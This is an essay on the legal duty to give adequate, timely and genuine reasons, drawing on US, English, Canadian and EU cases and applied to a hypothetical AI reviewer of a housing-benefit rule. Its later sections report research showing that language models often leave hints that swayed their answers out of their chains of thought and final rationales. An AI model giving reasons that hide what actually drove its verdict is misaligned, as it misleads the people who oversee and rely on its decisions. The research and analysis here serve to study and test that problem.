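Judges who review a public authority's decision treat its reasons as adequate if the reasons connect the facts the authority found to the choice it made and address the main points in dispute. They rarely have a checklist for this.

A reason can name the right factor and still be inadequate. "Two speeding convictions" would be a good principal reason for refusing a taxi licence if the credit standard applied. But suppose the applicant had argued that both convictions were more than five years old and that the licensing code excludes convictions that old. The reason would still be specific and true, but inadequate, because he could not tell whether the officer had rejected his argument or missed it.

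Adequate reasons can also support a bad decision. Bolinder (2026), writing about US courts, argues that a court should let even an unwise decision stand if the agency has explained it and rationally connected it to the purpose of the statute. The court must first decide whether the agency had the legal power to act.

### Airbags and seatbelts in *State Farm*

In 1977 the US government adopted a rule that new cars must protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers were planning to equip about 99% of new cars with automatic belts, most of which people could easily detach permanently. NHTSA decided that it could no longer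 count on a safety benefit worth the $1 billion cost, and withdrew the whole requirement.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) held that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which federal courts usually set aside agency decisions. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It will normally fail if it has done any of four things:

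- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem"
- given an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had
- reached a view so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it

NHTSA failed in the second way. If drivers were going to detach their belts, an obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Its explanation did not discuss that option, and all nine justices agreed that this omission invalidated the decision. The agency did not have to discuss every conceivable alternative, but it had to discuss airbags because they were already part of the rule it was withdrawing.

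The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start until the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted this as a matter for the agency's expertise, but thought NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Once someone reattaches an automatic belt, it protects them on every trip until they detach it, whereas they must fasten a manual belt each time. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts occasionally, so the rule might have turned many of them into regular users. The majority held that NHTSA could not dismiss this possibility just by citing "substantial uncertainty". The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation of this point was adequate, though "by no means a model", which suggests that adequacy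 depends partly on how closely a judge examines the reasons.

The Court sent the matter back without ordering anyone to fit airbags, and NHTSA could have withdrawn the rule again with better reasons. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the government instead adopted a new version of the requirement, phased in from September 1986. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) describes the *State Farm* duty as demanding and argues that the Supreme Court should keep it that way.

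### How short adequate reasons can be

In 1967 a group applied to open a national bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who licenses national banks, refused in a brief letter, writing that the factors in support were "not favorable". When the applicants asked him to reconsider, he refused again because he was "unable to reach a favorable conclusion as to the need factor". This time he listed the five institutions that already served the area, which together held about $40 million in deposits.

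An appeals court found the Comptroller's explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which both sides would present fresh evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). It held that the court should review the decision on the record the Comptroller already had and, if his explanation was too thin, obtain more explanation from him. The justices said his explanation "may have been curt" but plainly gave the deciding reason, that the town did not need another bank. The validity of his decision therefore depended on that finding. They left the appeals court to decide whether he had to explain it further, so the case is weaker support for one-line reasons than it first appears. A court can begin to review a curt reason if a judge can tell from it which finding to test.

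The English courts have a fuller test, which comes from a dispute over a mobile home. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 without planning permission on land she owned in the Green Belt, where planning policy allows building only in "very special circumstances". In 2002 a planning inspector granted permission for her alone, because she was a Gypsy, was seriously ill and had no other site to go to. The Court of Appeal quashed his decision. It wanted "a much fuller analysis" of why her hardship outweighed the policy, and it objected that he had not dealt with her years of unlawful occupation.

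In *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), the House of Lords restored a grant of planning permission. Lord Brown wrote that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, enabling the reader to understand why the decision was made and what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and need refer only to the main issues. A challenger must also show that the defect in the reasons caused her real prejudice, for example by leaving a substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful, or by leaving opponents of a development unable to tell how the policy behind its approval will affect later applications.

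The inspector's letter gave adequate reasons. The law and, by then, the facts were undisputed, so the inspector only had to judge whether one woman's hardship was grave enough. Lord Brown wrote that others might have decided differently, "but there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector". Her unlawful occupation was not a main issue, because her claim did not rest on how long she had lived there. The letter also described the site's history, so there was no ground for thinking the inspector had overlooked it.

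### Reasons addressed to the person affected

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the Court of Justice requires institutions to disclose their reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion". The Court treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

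People who must give reasons often leave out the connection between the facts and the decision. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in a public EU database to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. In 18 of them, the free text didn't explain why the cited rule applied. The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Users may also have received fuller notices than the database contains. Still, a statement like "this post breaks rule 4" is what one would expect from someone who treats giving reasons as a formality.

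The Canadian courts put more weight on the person who receives the reasons. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who, unknown to him, were Russian spies. In 2014 an official cancelled his certificate of citizenship, relying on an exception for children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), because the exception did not cover children whose parents lacked diplomatic privileges and immunities.

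The judges used the case to restate what makes a decision reasonable. They kept an earlier formula, "justification, transparency and intelligibility" (quoted in Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review*), and held that officials must justify their use of power "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it" (quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II*). An official's reasons should therefore show that she listened to the person's arguments. Two of the nine judges thought the new approach gave courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own, according to the Court's summary, *The Standard of Review* (2019). In a later case, *Pepa*, a decision failed partly because the decision-maker cited precedents without justifying why they applied to the facts (Mondaq, *Don't just do it—justify it*).

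### What makes the standard rise or fall

English and Canadian law disagree about whether more important decisions need better reasons. Lord Bridge "emphatically" rejected the idea in an earlier planning case, and in *Porter* Lord Brown suspected that the Court of Appeal had made this mistake out of concern for the Green Belt. Canadian courts consider the potential impact on the individual, which LexisNexis lists among the factors in reasonableness. If a decision could make someone lose her home, the reasons therefore need to address that consequence. The practical difference is probably smaller, because people argue harder when more is at stake, and each serious argument can become a main issue that even an English decision-maker has to resolve.

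The standard for adequate reasons is higher everywhere when a point is disputed. If a decision depended on a disputed fact, the reasons should show how the decision-maker resolved it. They may not need to mention points that nobody contests.

Decision-makers must also give fuller reasons when they change course. NHTSA had to explain why it was abandoning a policy it had adopted four years earlier. Mrs Porter's inspector explained well why he was departing from another inspector's 1998 decision to refuse her permission. The council's sites had since become full and her health was much worse. A decision that looks odd also needs careful explanation. Lord Brown contrasted her case with one in which an inspector had allowed a family to stay in the Green Belt mainly so that two children would not have to change schools. That result was so perplexing that the inspector needed to show he had applied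 the right test.

The standard is lower when readers already know the dispute. An English planning decision letter goes to parties who have just argued the case at an inquiry, so it need not repeat their arguments. The standard can also be lower when decisions are numerous and routine. In *Licensing Decisions of the Federal Banking Agencies*, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, recommended a reasoned opinion for every refusal to license a new bank, because such decisions are important and few. It expected few approvals of new branches to need explaining, because branch applications are numerous and many approvals are routine.

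No court in these cases requires decision-makers to answer every argument. One English judge called that an "unjustifiable burden", and another remarked that an inspector "is not writing an examination paper". Canadian judges must not conduct a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", a phrase Daly quotes in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*. Answering every argument would also make a serious objection harder to find among the trivial ones.

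### The housing-benefit rationale under the adequacy standard

*State Farm* is a closer precedent for the approval of the housing-benefit rule than anything in credit law or the GDPR, because it concerned the reasons for a general rule. It applies to US federal agencies and so does not bind the city, but its test is well suited to assessing the AI reviewer's one-sentence rationale.

The reviewer starts well by taking the 2% error rate from the relevant data and connecting that data to the verdict with a comparison of savings and costs. The rationale is about as curt as the Comptroller's second letter, but a judge could tell which findings to test.

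It could be disputed whether the 15% error rate for self-employed claimants is an important aspect of the problem. The city could point out that the rule wrongly suspended only 30 self-employed claims in a test of 5,000. But those 30 are a large share of the errors, and the note about the disparity is an objection to the figure on which the approval relies. Most judges would probably treat the error rate as a main issue. The rationale fails because it does not mention that rate, as NHTSA's explanation failed for a similar omission.

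The note's presence in the file would not be enough to show that the reviewer took it into account. Lord Brown did infer, in Mrs Porter's favour, that the inspector had considered the history he was accused of ignoring, but he relied on the inspector's own letter, which described that history. The reviewer's text contains no trace of the note. A stock sentence would not fix the problem either. Mrs Porter's inspector wrote that he had considered all other matters and found none weighty enough to change his mind, which is acceptable for side issues but does not show how he resolved a main one.

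The rationale has two smaller faults. If the city used to keep paying while it made checks, the rule changes that practice, and the reviewer does not explain why. The tenants also have not seen the file, so the reviewer cannot rely on them to fill gaps in the rationale, as parties to a planning inquiry could.

The rule may still be a good one. The usual remedy would be to send it back, and the reviewer could then approve it again.

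### A version that would pass

The following rationale supports the same verdict. Its amounts of money, recovery rate and time limit are newly invented and assumed to be in the file.

> The rule to suspend payment while the city checks a claim is approved. The city now keeps paying during the check and, according to the cost estimate, recovers only a third of what it overpays. Suspending payment would save €400,000 a year and cost €300,000 to run. In the test, the rule wrongly suspended 100 of 5,000 claims (2%). The test results confirm an objection in the file that the errors fall heavily on self-employed claimants, with 30 of their 200 claims (15%) wrongly suspended, against 70 of 4,800 others (1.5%). Exempting the self-employed would prevent those 30 errors, but it would also cut the savings to €280,000 and barely lower the cost, so the rule would no longer pay for itself. The plan requires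 staff to finish each check within five working days and then pay whatever the city owes, so a tenant whose payment was wrongly suspended would get the money late but in full. That delay is acceptable given the savings. The city can withdraw the rule within a day, but this would not help a tenant who had already fallen behind with the rent.

The first paragraph explains the change of practice. The second reports the objection fairly and settles the factual question it raises. The third gives a reason for rejecting the obvious alternative, which NHTSA failed to do with airbags. The reviewer need not discuss every other possible design, but if the file included a proposal for a higher income threshold for the self-employed, it would be safer to answer that too.

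Many people would reject this reasoning because the city gains €100,000 a year while self-employed tenants bear a large share of the burden. A Canadian judge might also ask what happens to a tenant whose rent falls due during the five days. But a councillor who reads the text can see that the reviewer accepted a tenfold disparity for the savings, and can object to that directly.

### Fluent reasons for any verdict

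The same file would support the opposite verdict:

> The rule is rejected. It would save only €100,000 a year after costs. In the test it wrongly suspended 15% of self-employed claims, ten times the rate for others. The file contains no evidence that landlords will wait five working days for the rent. If the self-employed were exempted, the rule would cost more than it saves.

This version would probably pass as well. A language model can generate either text on request, which is a serious objection to using adequacy as a test of an AI reviewer. A human official who has to answer an objection in writing must think about it at least long enough to write the answer. If NHTSA did not discuss airbags, that was good evidence that it had not considered them. A model may produce the discussion after the verdict is fixed, so a good answer is much weaker evidence that the objection was weighed. Lord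 Bridge worried that strict review would test officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning", and language models are especially good at drafting. Brandes found that automatic checks on decision records have a similar limit, because a false record passes all of them.

The reply is that an answer to an objection makes claims about the file, and someone can check them whatever process produced the text.

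| Claim in the approval | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The rule wrongly suspended 30 of 200 self-employed claims | Count them in the test results |
| An exemption would cut the savings to €280,000 | Recalculate from the cost estimate |
| Staff must finish each check within five working days | Read the plan, and later compare it with the dates of real checks |
| The delay is an acceptable price for the savings | Nothing in the file settles this, so a person has to judge it |

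If the plan allowed twenty working days, the reviewer's answer to the objection would fail, and so would the approval. The original rationale could not be challenged this way, because its claims about errors, savings and withdrawal could all be true and still leave the objection unanswered.

The reply is good, but it changes the test's purpose. Checking the text against the file shows whether the plan has a sound defence, not whether that defence produced the approval, so the city learns more about the rule than about the reviewer. The check also depends on what is in the file. If nobody had written the note, the reviewer could have left out the disparity without visibly ignoring an objection, and a reader would have had to find the 15% in the test results herself.

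## Reasons given afterwards and reasons that were not the real ones

A sound defence of a decision may have nothing to do with the actual reasons for it. Courts mostly address this problem indirectly, by controlling when an authority may give its reasons and who may give them.

Suppose the officer who refused the taxi licence wrote "two speeding convictions" in his letter. That reason could have four separate properties:

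- He gave it at the time, in the letter itself and not a year later in court.
- It came from the decider, the person with the power to refuse, and not from a lawyer or a colleague.
- It was sincere, meaning he believed that the convictions were why he refused.
- It was faithful, meaning the convictions did in fact lead him to refuse.

A reason can have some of these properties and lack others. The officer may have disliked the applicant's manner, searched the file for a problem and honestly concluded that the convictions settled the matter. If he would have licensed a more agreeable driver with the same record, his reason was timely, his own and sincere, but not faithful. A lawyer who read his emails a year later might correctly identify the dislike, and her account would be faithful, but late and not his own. If the officer knew he was acting on dislike and cited the convictions to hide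 it, his reason was a pretext.

### Reasons that come too late

The American rule on timing comes from a dispute over shares. A utility holding company needed approval for a reorganisation plan from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. While the SEC was considering successive plans, the company's managers bought preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the final plan, these would have become shares with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC found no fraud but made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It reasoned that courts already barred people in positions of trust from trading in this way.

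In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the SEC had based its order on a rule it attributed to the courts, but courts had no such rule. The SEC then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on that ground, because the SEC had not relied on it when it acted. The order had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

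Courts don't apply this rule to everyone. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court's reasons were wrong. The *Chenery* majority explained the difference by who has the power to decide. An appeals court can supply a better legal ground because it has the power to decide the law. But Congress gave the SEC the policy choice of whether managers may trade during a reorganisation, so a court that supplied the missing reason would be making that choice for the SEC.

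Justice Black, dissenting, could not see how "more words or different words" would make the SEC's purpose clearer. He was right that the SEC could reach the same result. It reconsidered the case, this time relying on its own experience, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The managers lost both times, but the second order rested on a judgment that the SEC had actually made and could expect others to quote back to it in later cases.

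The rule also applies when the agency itself gives the late reasons. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people brought to the country as children stay and work. Her only reason was the Attorney General's conclusion that the programme was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo. In it she added that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as sending a message that the government would enforce immigration law.

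In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court disregarded the reasons Nielsen had added to Duke's. An agency whose reasons are inadequate can either explain more fully the reasons it had at the time or make a new decision, for any reasons, by following the procedure for new decisions. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reason. The majority held that doubtful legality was a different reason from illegality, because an agency might leave a doubtful programme alone but would presumably have to do something about an illegal one.

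Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule restrained only the lawyers who defend an agency in court. Chief Justice Roberts answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker", and gave three grounds for the rule. It lets people respond to an agency's reasons while that still matters, gives some confidence that the reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares courts and litigants from dealing with reasons that keep changing. Only the second ground concerns whether a reason was real, and the date it was given is a rough guide to that. Brandes similarly says that when someone writes a decision record afterwards, a reader cannot tell an accurate account from an invented excuse.

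The English case of *Ermakov* (1996) shows how a rule that favours reasons given at the time of a decision can exclude the real one. Westminster City Council told a man who had moved his family from Greece that they were intentionally homeless, because they could have stayed in their home there. When he went to court, the council's officer gave evidence that the real reason was that he did not believe the family's account of harassment in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let this replace the reason in the council's letter. An authority may use later evidence to clarify its reasons, and in exceptional cases to correct them, but not to substitute different ones. If the officer's evidence was true, the court excluded the council's real reason and held it to a different one. The rule is still defensible, because the family had prepared their case against the letter and an authority could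 otherwise change its reasons whenever it was losing.

The rules on who may write the reasons are looser. Duke and Nielsen were different people, but Nielsen could have elaborated on Duke's reason because she spoke for the same department. For these purposes the decision-maker is an office, and its staff can draft the reasons as long as the official adopts them. Automation could make adoption an empty formality. Brandes cites Cobbe, a writer on English law, who suggests that the law may need a way for an official to show that she did not simply adopt an automated system's output.

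### The contrived reason for a census question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The Census Bureau predicted that the question would deter some noncitizens from responding, which could make the count less accurate. The only reason Ross gave for accepting that risk was that the Department of Justice had asked for better data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

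In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority found this explanation reasonable on its face, but a different majority rejected it because it did not appear to be the real reason. According to Willamette Law Online's 2019 summary of the case, Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

The evidence came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing showed that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his own job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get two offices that do not enforce the Act to request the question. The Department of Justice's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce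 staff contributed heavily to the Justice Department's request letter. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The majority concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to Ross.

Under the judgment, officials may take office with their minds made up, ask lawyers to find support for a policy, and have political motives they never mention. A court may not reject a stated reason just because there were also unstated ones. Ross's explanation failed because the stated reason seemed to have played no real part in his decision. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity, and warned that opponents of any policy could now allege pretext.

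Courts also rarely let anyone question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court held that the agents' lawyers should not have been allowed to question him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. Judges may not be questioned that way about their judgments, and the Court thought administrators deserved the same respect. A later case, *Overton Park*, allows an exception on a strong showing of bad faith. Even in the census case, where the Court thought most of the additional questioning justified, Ross himself never had to testify, so his question might have stayed on the census if he had left fewer emails.

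| Property of the reason | How courts reviewing an authority treat it |
|---|---|
| Given at the time | They enforce it strictly, though the authority may elaborate or decide again |
| From the decider | They do not let judges or lawyers supply the reason, but staff may draft it |
| Sincere | They presume it unless there is strong evidence of pretext |
| Faithful | They do not test it separately |

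The courts in these cases did not ask whether an official who sincerely believed his stated reason was mistaken about why he made the decision. The text of Regulation B goes further, because it requires lenders to describe the factors they actually considered.

### Why the law can tolerate unfaithful reasons from people

People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one, and that these explanations are accurate when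 the real cause is also the plausible one.

An official choosing between policies has more time and training than a shopper, but it would be surprising if this never happened to officials. There is a reasonable argument that the law can live with it:

1. Honest officials often cannot tell what moved them, so a strict duty to give faithful reasons would demand something they cannot reliably do.
2. A public reason binds the decider in later cases, whatever caused the original decision.
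3. Other people can test the reason against the record.
4. The reason comes from someone who has to answer for it.
5. The public therefore gets most of what it needs from a reason, even an unfaithful one.

A stated reason that did not cause a decision can still matter, largely because it can bind later decisions. Suppose a planning inspector says he granted permission because the applicant was gravely ill and had nowhere else to go, when in fact he just liked her. The next applicant in the same position can cite that decision. If the inspector refuses, he has to find a difference between the two applicants that he is willing to defend.

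The argument is weakest on bias. If the taxi officer dislikes applicants with a certain accent but sincerely blames their driving records, each refusal letter will match the applicant's file and he will be ready to defend it. The bias would appear only if someone compared the drivers he refused with those he licensed on similar records. Tolerating unfaithful reasons is therefore a concession to the limits of what courts can find out about people, and it harms applicants like these.

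### Which premises hold for an AI reviewer

Language models, like people, are probably unreliable when they report their own reasons, and researchers have tested this in experiments. But this unreliability is less of an excuse for a model than for a person. Courts accept an official's account partly because they have little other evidence, whereas an operator can run experiments on its own AI reviewer.

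By default, the reviewer's reasons do not bind it in later cases. Even if the city added old rationales to each new file, the reviewer might explain them away. The city could bind the reviewer more firmly by turning a stated reason into a standing limit that ordinary software enforces, although the commitment would then be the city's. A new version of the model may also treat the same plan differently without anyone noticing, whereas a new official has to explain any departure from a predecessor's decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that some updates to a government AI system should count as amending the rule it applies, so that the agency would have to follow a new procedure.

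The premise about testing against the record does hold, since people can check a model's claims against the file as easily as an official's.

Nobody answers for the reviewer's reasons as Ross had to answer for his. A model can't lose its post or its reputation over a bad explanation. A city official could restore some of that accountability by signing the rationale and defending it before the council. She could honestly say that she found the reasons persuasive, but she could not vouch that they were why the reviewer approved the plan. It is also unclear what it would mean for a model to give a sincere reason, since nobody has established that models hold beliefs about why they produced an output.

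Two of the premises therefore fail unless the city acts to restore them. If it doesn't, the argument gives little support for tolerating unfaithful reasons from an AI reviewer.

The contrary view is that machines could eventually be easier to hold to account than officials. Caputo suggests that advances in AI research may permit "forms of substantive verification impossible with human administrators". He presents this as more speculative than the rest of his proposal. Under that proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. Such an audit might show that an AI reviewer usually makes good decisions without showing that its stated reasons are the real ones.

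Even so, the main objections to questioning officials do not apply to software. *Morgan* rests on respect for the official, and the census judgment describes inquiries into motive as an intrusion by one branch of government into another. Giving an AI reviewer the same plan a thousand times raises neither concern. The reviewer can also be tested with the reason it cited removed from the plan, whereas no court could rerun Ross's decision from early 2017 without the Voting Rights Act to see whether he still wanted the citizenship question.

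Suppose the city ran that kind of test on the housing-benefit approval. The reviewer approves the rule just as often when the file lists the error rate as 6% instead of 2%, but always rejects it when the savings fall below the cost. The savings made a difference, and the 2% error rate probably did not. Under the standard from the census case, a court might well accept the rationale, because at least one of its stated reasons was real. Judges adopted that lenient standard for people, whose decisions they cannot rerun. A city that can rerun its reviewer has much less excuse for accepting a stated reason that made no difference.

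### The housing-benefit rationale before and after the verdict

The invented rationale begins with "Approved". A language model generates text in order, and each new word depends on the words before it. The sentence about the 2% error rate therefore cannot have influenced the verdict, unless the model had already produced reasoning that the rationale leaves out. A court would still treat the reasons as given at the time, because the legally relevant moment is when the authority acts, and the city had not yet acted. The city could make the reviewer write its reasons before its verdict. Those reasons could then influence the verdict, but they might also be an argument for an approval that was already likely, like the opinion of a judge who starts from the outcome.

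Now suppose a councillor asks a month later about the self-employed claimants. The city puts the question to the reviewer, which answers:

> I considered the disparity, but the savings outweighed it.

In this run, the reviewer has the file and its old verdict but no memory of reaching it. A different model with the same papers could have written the same sentence. *Regents* is a close precedent for rejecting the answer. Nielsen's later memo also said that people's reliance on DACA did not outweigh the reasons for ending it, but the majority held that Duke had failed to consider that reliance because her own memo did not address it. The reviewer's answer cannot show that it weighed the disparity when it approved the rule.

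It would be better to have the reviewer decide again, with a real possibility that it rejects the plan. As in *Chenery*, it may properly reach the same result for better reasons. But a model can make a fresh decision in seconds, while the SEC took a long time, so the city could keep running the reviewer until it approved the plan with a good answer to the objection, and discard the other attempts. The city would then be doing much the same job as Ross's policy director.

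A second model might also have written the rationale. If the reviewer wrote four pages and the second model condensed them, the summary may have left out the objection. The city could then rely on the four pages to show how the reviewer dealt with the objection, because they existed when the reviewer gave its verdict. But if the second model received only the plan and the word "Approved", it wrote a justification for a decision it didn't make, as lawyers do when they defend an agency. An official can strike out a sentence in a clerk's draft that was not her reason, but the reviewer normally never receives the summary. If the city asked the reviewer to confirm the wording, its "yes" would also be generated text.

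| How the rationale came about | Given at the time? | From the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer wrote its reasons, then its verdict | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer wrote its verdict, then its reasons | Yes | Yes |
| The reviewer answered a question a month later | No | Yes, but from a new run |
| A second model condensed the reviewer's reasoning before the city acted | Yes | Indirectly |
| A second model composed reasons from the plan and the verdict | Only if the city had not yet acted | No |

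Any of these five ways could have produced the same three reasons, word for word, so the city should state on the rationale which system wrote it, when, and from what. Under *Regents*, a text from the third row could at most elaborate on reasons the reviewer had already given. Under *Chenery*, a text from the last row would not count as the reviewer's reasons.

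## Whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful and help their readers

An approval rationale that the AI reviewer wrote itself, before the city acted, would satisfy a court on timing and authorship. It could still omit what led to the approval. Courts seldom test whether stated reasons were the real ones, but researchers can test this directly on language models. They have also studied how such texts affect readers, which is a separate question because an inaccurate account might still help a reader spot a bad decision.

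### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes each word by calculating what is likely to come next, given its instructions, the file and the text so far. If the verdict comes first, the model writes its rationale after the word "Approved", so it is likely to write the reasons people usually give for an approval, such as a low error rate or a large saving. It can write these reasons without any access to how it reached the verdict.

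Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, in a text called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The reasoning can then influence the verdict, but so can a phrase in the file that doesn't appear in the reasoning, because the file is still part of the input.

A note that lawyers have cleared a plan could also shape the reasoning itself, by making a model more likely to write arguments in the plan's favour. Those arguments would all contribute to the approval, but the text would omit the note that prompted them. Similarly, a teacher who knows which pupil wrote an essay may find more to praise in it and raise the mark for each point, without mentioning the pupil's reputation in her comments.

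Readers often don't see a model's chain of thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of it. One approval may therefore come with a chain of thought, a summary and a rationale in the final answer, and a factor that appears in one may be missing from the others.

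### Testing a rationale by changing the file

In the standard test, a tester changes one fact in the input, as the city could do with the error rate, and reruns the model. If the verdict changes, the tester checks whether the rationale mentions that fact. The test does not require access to the model's inner workings.

Suppose the file on the housing-benefit rule is labelled "cleared by the legal team", and the city runs the reviewer 100 times on each of three versions of the file. These figures are invented too.

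| Version of the file | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| With the label, error rate 2% | 90 |
| Without the label, error rate 2% | 40 |
| With the label, error rate 6% | 85 |

Every rationale cites the error rate and none mentions the label. Removing the label reduces approvals by 50, far more than chance could explain. Tripling the error rate reduces them by only 5, which could easily be chance with 100 runs of each version. On these figures, at least 50 of the 90 approvals depended on the label, although nobody can tell which ones. The rationales therefore cite a fact that made little difference and omit the one that made the most, which would violate Regulation B if a lender did it in its letters.

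The label may still have been a good reason to approve the plan. If the rationale had cited it, a councillor could have asked the lawyers what they had checked. She might have learned that they had considered only the city's legal powers, or that the planning model had written the label.

The test can mislead if the error rate matters much more in a file without the label. Suppose a fourth version, with no label and an error rate of 6%, gets only 5 approvals. Lowering the error rate to 2% would then add 35 approvals without the label but only 5 with it, and a Shapley value would average these effects and credit the error rate with 20. In that case the reviewer does respond to the error rate, but the label removes most of its effect.

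The reviewer may also treat the lack of legal clearance as a warning sign, in which case deleting the label does more than remove a recommendation. Changing "cleared by" to "received by" would be a fairer comparison. The test can find only influences that someone has thought to vary, so these runs would not show whether the reviewer also favours plans with long cover notes.

### Experiments with planted hints

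Researchers often run this test on multiple-choice questions. They add a hint that points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one, and see whether the model switches to it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that those hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

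Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more complete.

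Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key obtained without permission. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer.

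This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that were added text, and the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better. The models acknowledged the answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. The legal team's label is most like the professor's opinion, since both give the model someone qualified to defer to.

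These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and what they count as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young thinks this is partly because the new hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The most relevant result for approval rationales is that the models acknowledged the hint far less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer without asking what had influenced them. Whatever the cause, a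 city that kept only the final rationale would usually have no record of the acknowledgement.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, and leaving out such a hint is not unfaithful, so the figure does not show that these models were much less faithful than Young's.

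Mehta also tried to make the models mention hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100%, but it also reduced their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and increased how often they followed the hints by 23.7 points.

With the same instruction but no hint in the question, 68.2% of 220 responses still seemed to report one. That figure may be too high, because Mehta searched for keywords including "hint" and "notice" and so would have counted a response stating that there were no hints. The result is still a reason for caution if a city wants to tell its reviewer to list every influence. If the reviewer listed the legal team's label every time, the list would not show whether the label had made a difference.

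### Language models as judges

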